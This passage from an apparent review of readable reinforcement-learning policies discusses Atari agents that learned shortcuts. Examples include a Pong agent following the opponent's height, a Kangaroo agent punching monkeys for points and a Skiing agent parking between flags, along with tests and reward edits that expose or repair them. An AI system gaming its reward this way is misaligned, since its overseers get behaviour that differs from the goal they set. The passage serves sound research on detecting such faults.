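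Delfosse and colleagues corrected similar problems by changing the reward and retraining. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. With an extra reward for progress towards the joey, SCoBots completed the level.

Skiing was harder to correct. The game gives its large reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the average score improved from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. A new rule in a tree program could also replace one wrong goal with another, as their first correction did, so a person who edits a policy still needs to watch it play.

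Kohler and colleagues edited their Tennis program to improve its play, not to correct a wrong goal. Their programs couldn't match the network, whose strategy divides naturally into one for playing above the net and one for playing below it. They distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote a rule that chooses between them by checking whether Player.y − Enemy.y is above 0. The combined policy did better than single programs with 32 or 64 nodes. CART could have chosen the same test for the top of a 64-node tree, but it picks each test for its immediate benefit, so it may have missed a division that only helps further down. The edit shows that a person can improve a program by adding knowledge of the game.

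### Finding a fault that nobody knew about

When Kohler and colleagues changed a line of the policy's code, the agent's behaviour changed as the new line implied, so there is little doubt that the code controls what the agent does. The edits are much weaker evidence that readers can find faults. Kohler and colleagues already knew about the Pong shortcut from the work on SCoBots, and they took the goal of Seaquest from its manual. Their Pong program also has only six conditions, and a text search for "Enemy" would have found the right one.

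The original discovery is better evidence. Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, although Pong is one of the simplest and most familiar games in the field. Reading a path through a tree led them to suspect this specific shortcut, which the saliency maps had not done. They then confirmed it with altered games. Kohler and colleagues' 2025 comparison also cites work on SYMPOL, the method that trains trees directly, as an example of using readable policies to detect misalignment.

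Reading a policy can also reveal what it leaves out. Kohler and colleagues found that the most important features in their 16-node programs did not include the divers in Seaquest or the joey in Kangaroo. Anyone who knows that the player is supposed to rescue these characters would find that suspicious. In an unfamiliar task, a reader might not notice that something important was missing.

Testing revealed other faults. Siboni and colleagues ran their steel-mill program on unusual cases and found that it could stall, and Bastani and colleagues needed a solver to find the starting position from which their Pong tree would lose. In both cases, reading the policy was more useful for explaining or repairing the fault than for finding it.

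The people who found the Pong shortcut had also designed the agent, so their success doesn't show how well other readers would do. The 19 practitioners in Kohler and colleagues' study gave INTERPRETER's Pong program the highest trust rating of the four policies, but nobody asked them to look for faults. If they saw the program before the edit, they gave that rating to a policy that relied on the opponent's height. A better study would hide a known fault in some programs and ask readers which ones they would trust. Greydanus and colleagues' study with students did something similar for saliency maps.

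Attention maps are harder to turn into repairs because they have no line of code to change, but they can still help with diagnosis. Beylier and colleagues used saliency-based profiles to predict that changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout would ruin some agents' performance. A developer could then vary the colours during training or hide the misleading object, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong. However, the developer must first recognise that the highlighted object is a problem, and in Pong the opponent looked like something the agent should watch.

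### How common the shortcuts are

*HackAtari* provides altered versions of many Atari games, which researchers use to test agents trained on the originals. The games' source code isn't public, so the tool changes the game's memory while it runs. For LazyEnemy, it has to overwrite the opponent's height in memory cell 21. A second copy in cell 50 is no use, because the game restores it at the next step. These are some of the average scores:

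| Game and change | PPO agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | PPO agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms Pacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
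| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The first three rows are the most informative because agents trained on the altered games did about as well as agents trained and tested on the originals. The changes therefore didn't make the games much harder, and the drops must come from what the original agents had learned. Boxing with one arm is harder for people too. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the altered game scored nothing, so a score of zero there doesn't show that the original agent relied on a shortcut. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo also removes the points for punching them, which were probably the agent's main source of reward.

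*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to more than 224 changes in over 33 games. It focuses on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. An agent that fails at a harder game may just lack the skill, but that explanation is less convincing when the game has become easier. Every type of agent tested did worse on average across 17 games. Agents trained with IMPALA, a method that spreads training over many machines, still played above human level on average.

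Blüml and colleagues also compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games, after making one change to each game. People improved on 13 of the games, while IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance on 10, and the other neural agents generally lost more. These counts make the problem look more common than it is, because the researchers picked changes on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. The comparison also favours people, who had already played the original game for about half an hour and could keep learning during 15 minutes with the altered version, while the agents couldn't learn during the test.

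The readable agents did better, but they also relied on shortcuts, which someone still has to notice. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. Part of this advantage comes from the object list rather than the tree, since an agent that never receives an object's colour can't depend on it. Object-centric agents with neural networks were also insensitive to changes in colour. When the gameplay changed, all the object-centric agents performed much worse on most games.

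For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the original games and found that the agents did worse on most of the altered versions, including some easier ones. They caution that some changes are not fair tests because they alter the objective or the best strategy. Several of these researchers also worked on HackAtari, SCoBots and INTERPRETER, so most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

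Kintsugi, a 2026 method, takes the idea behind the Pong edit further by repairing faulty policies through edits to a set of executable rules. Faster tests should help with such repairs, and in JAXtari an agent that receives object lists can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on a single graphics processor. JAXtari can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, which HackAtari cannot do because the game's memory doesn't contain their positions. This would be a good test of INTERPRETER's Kangaroo programs, which have the ladders' positions built into their thresholds.
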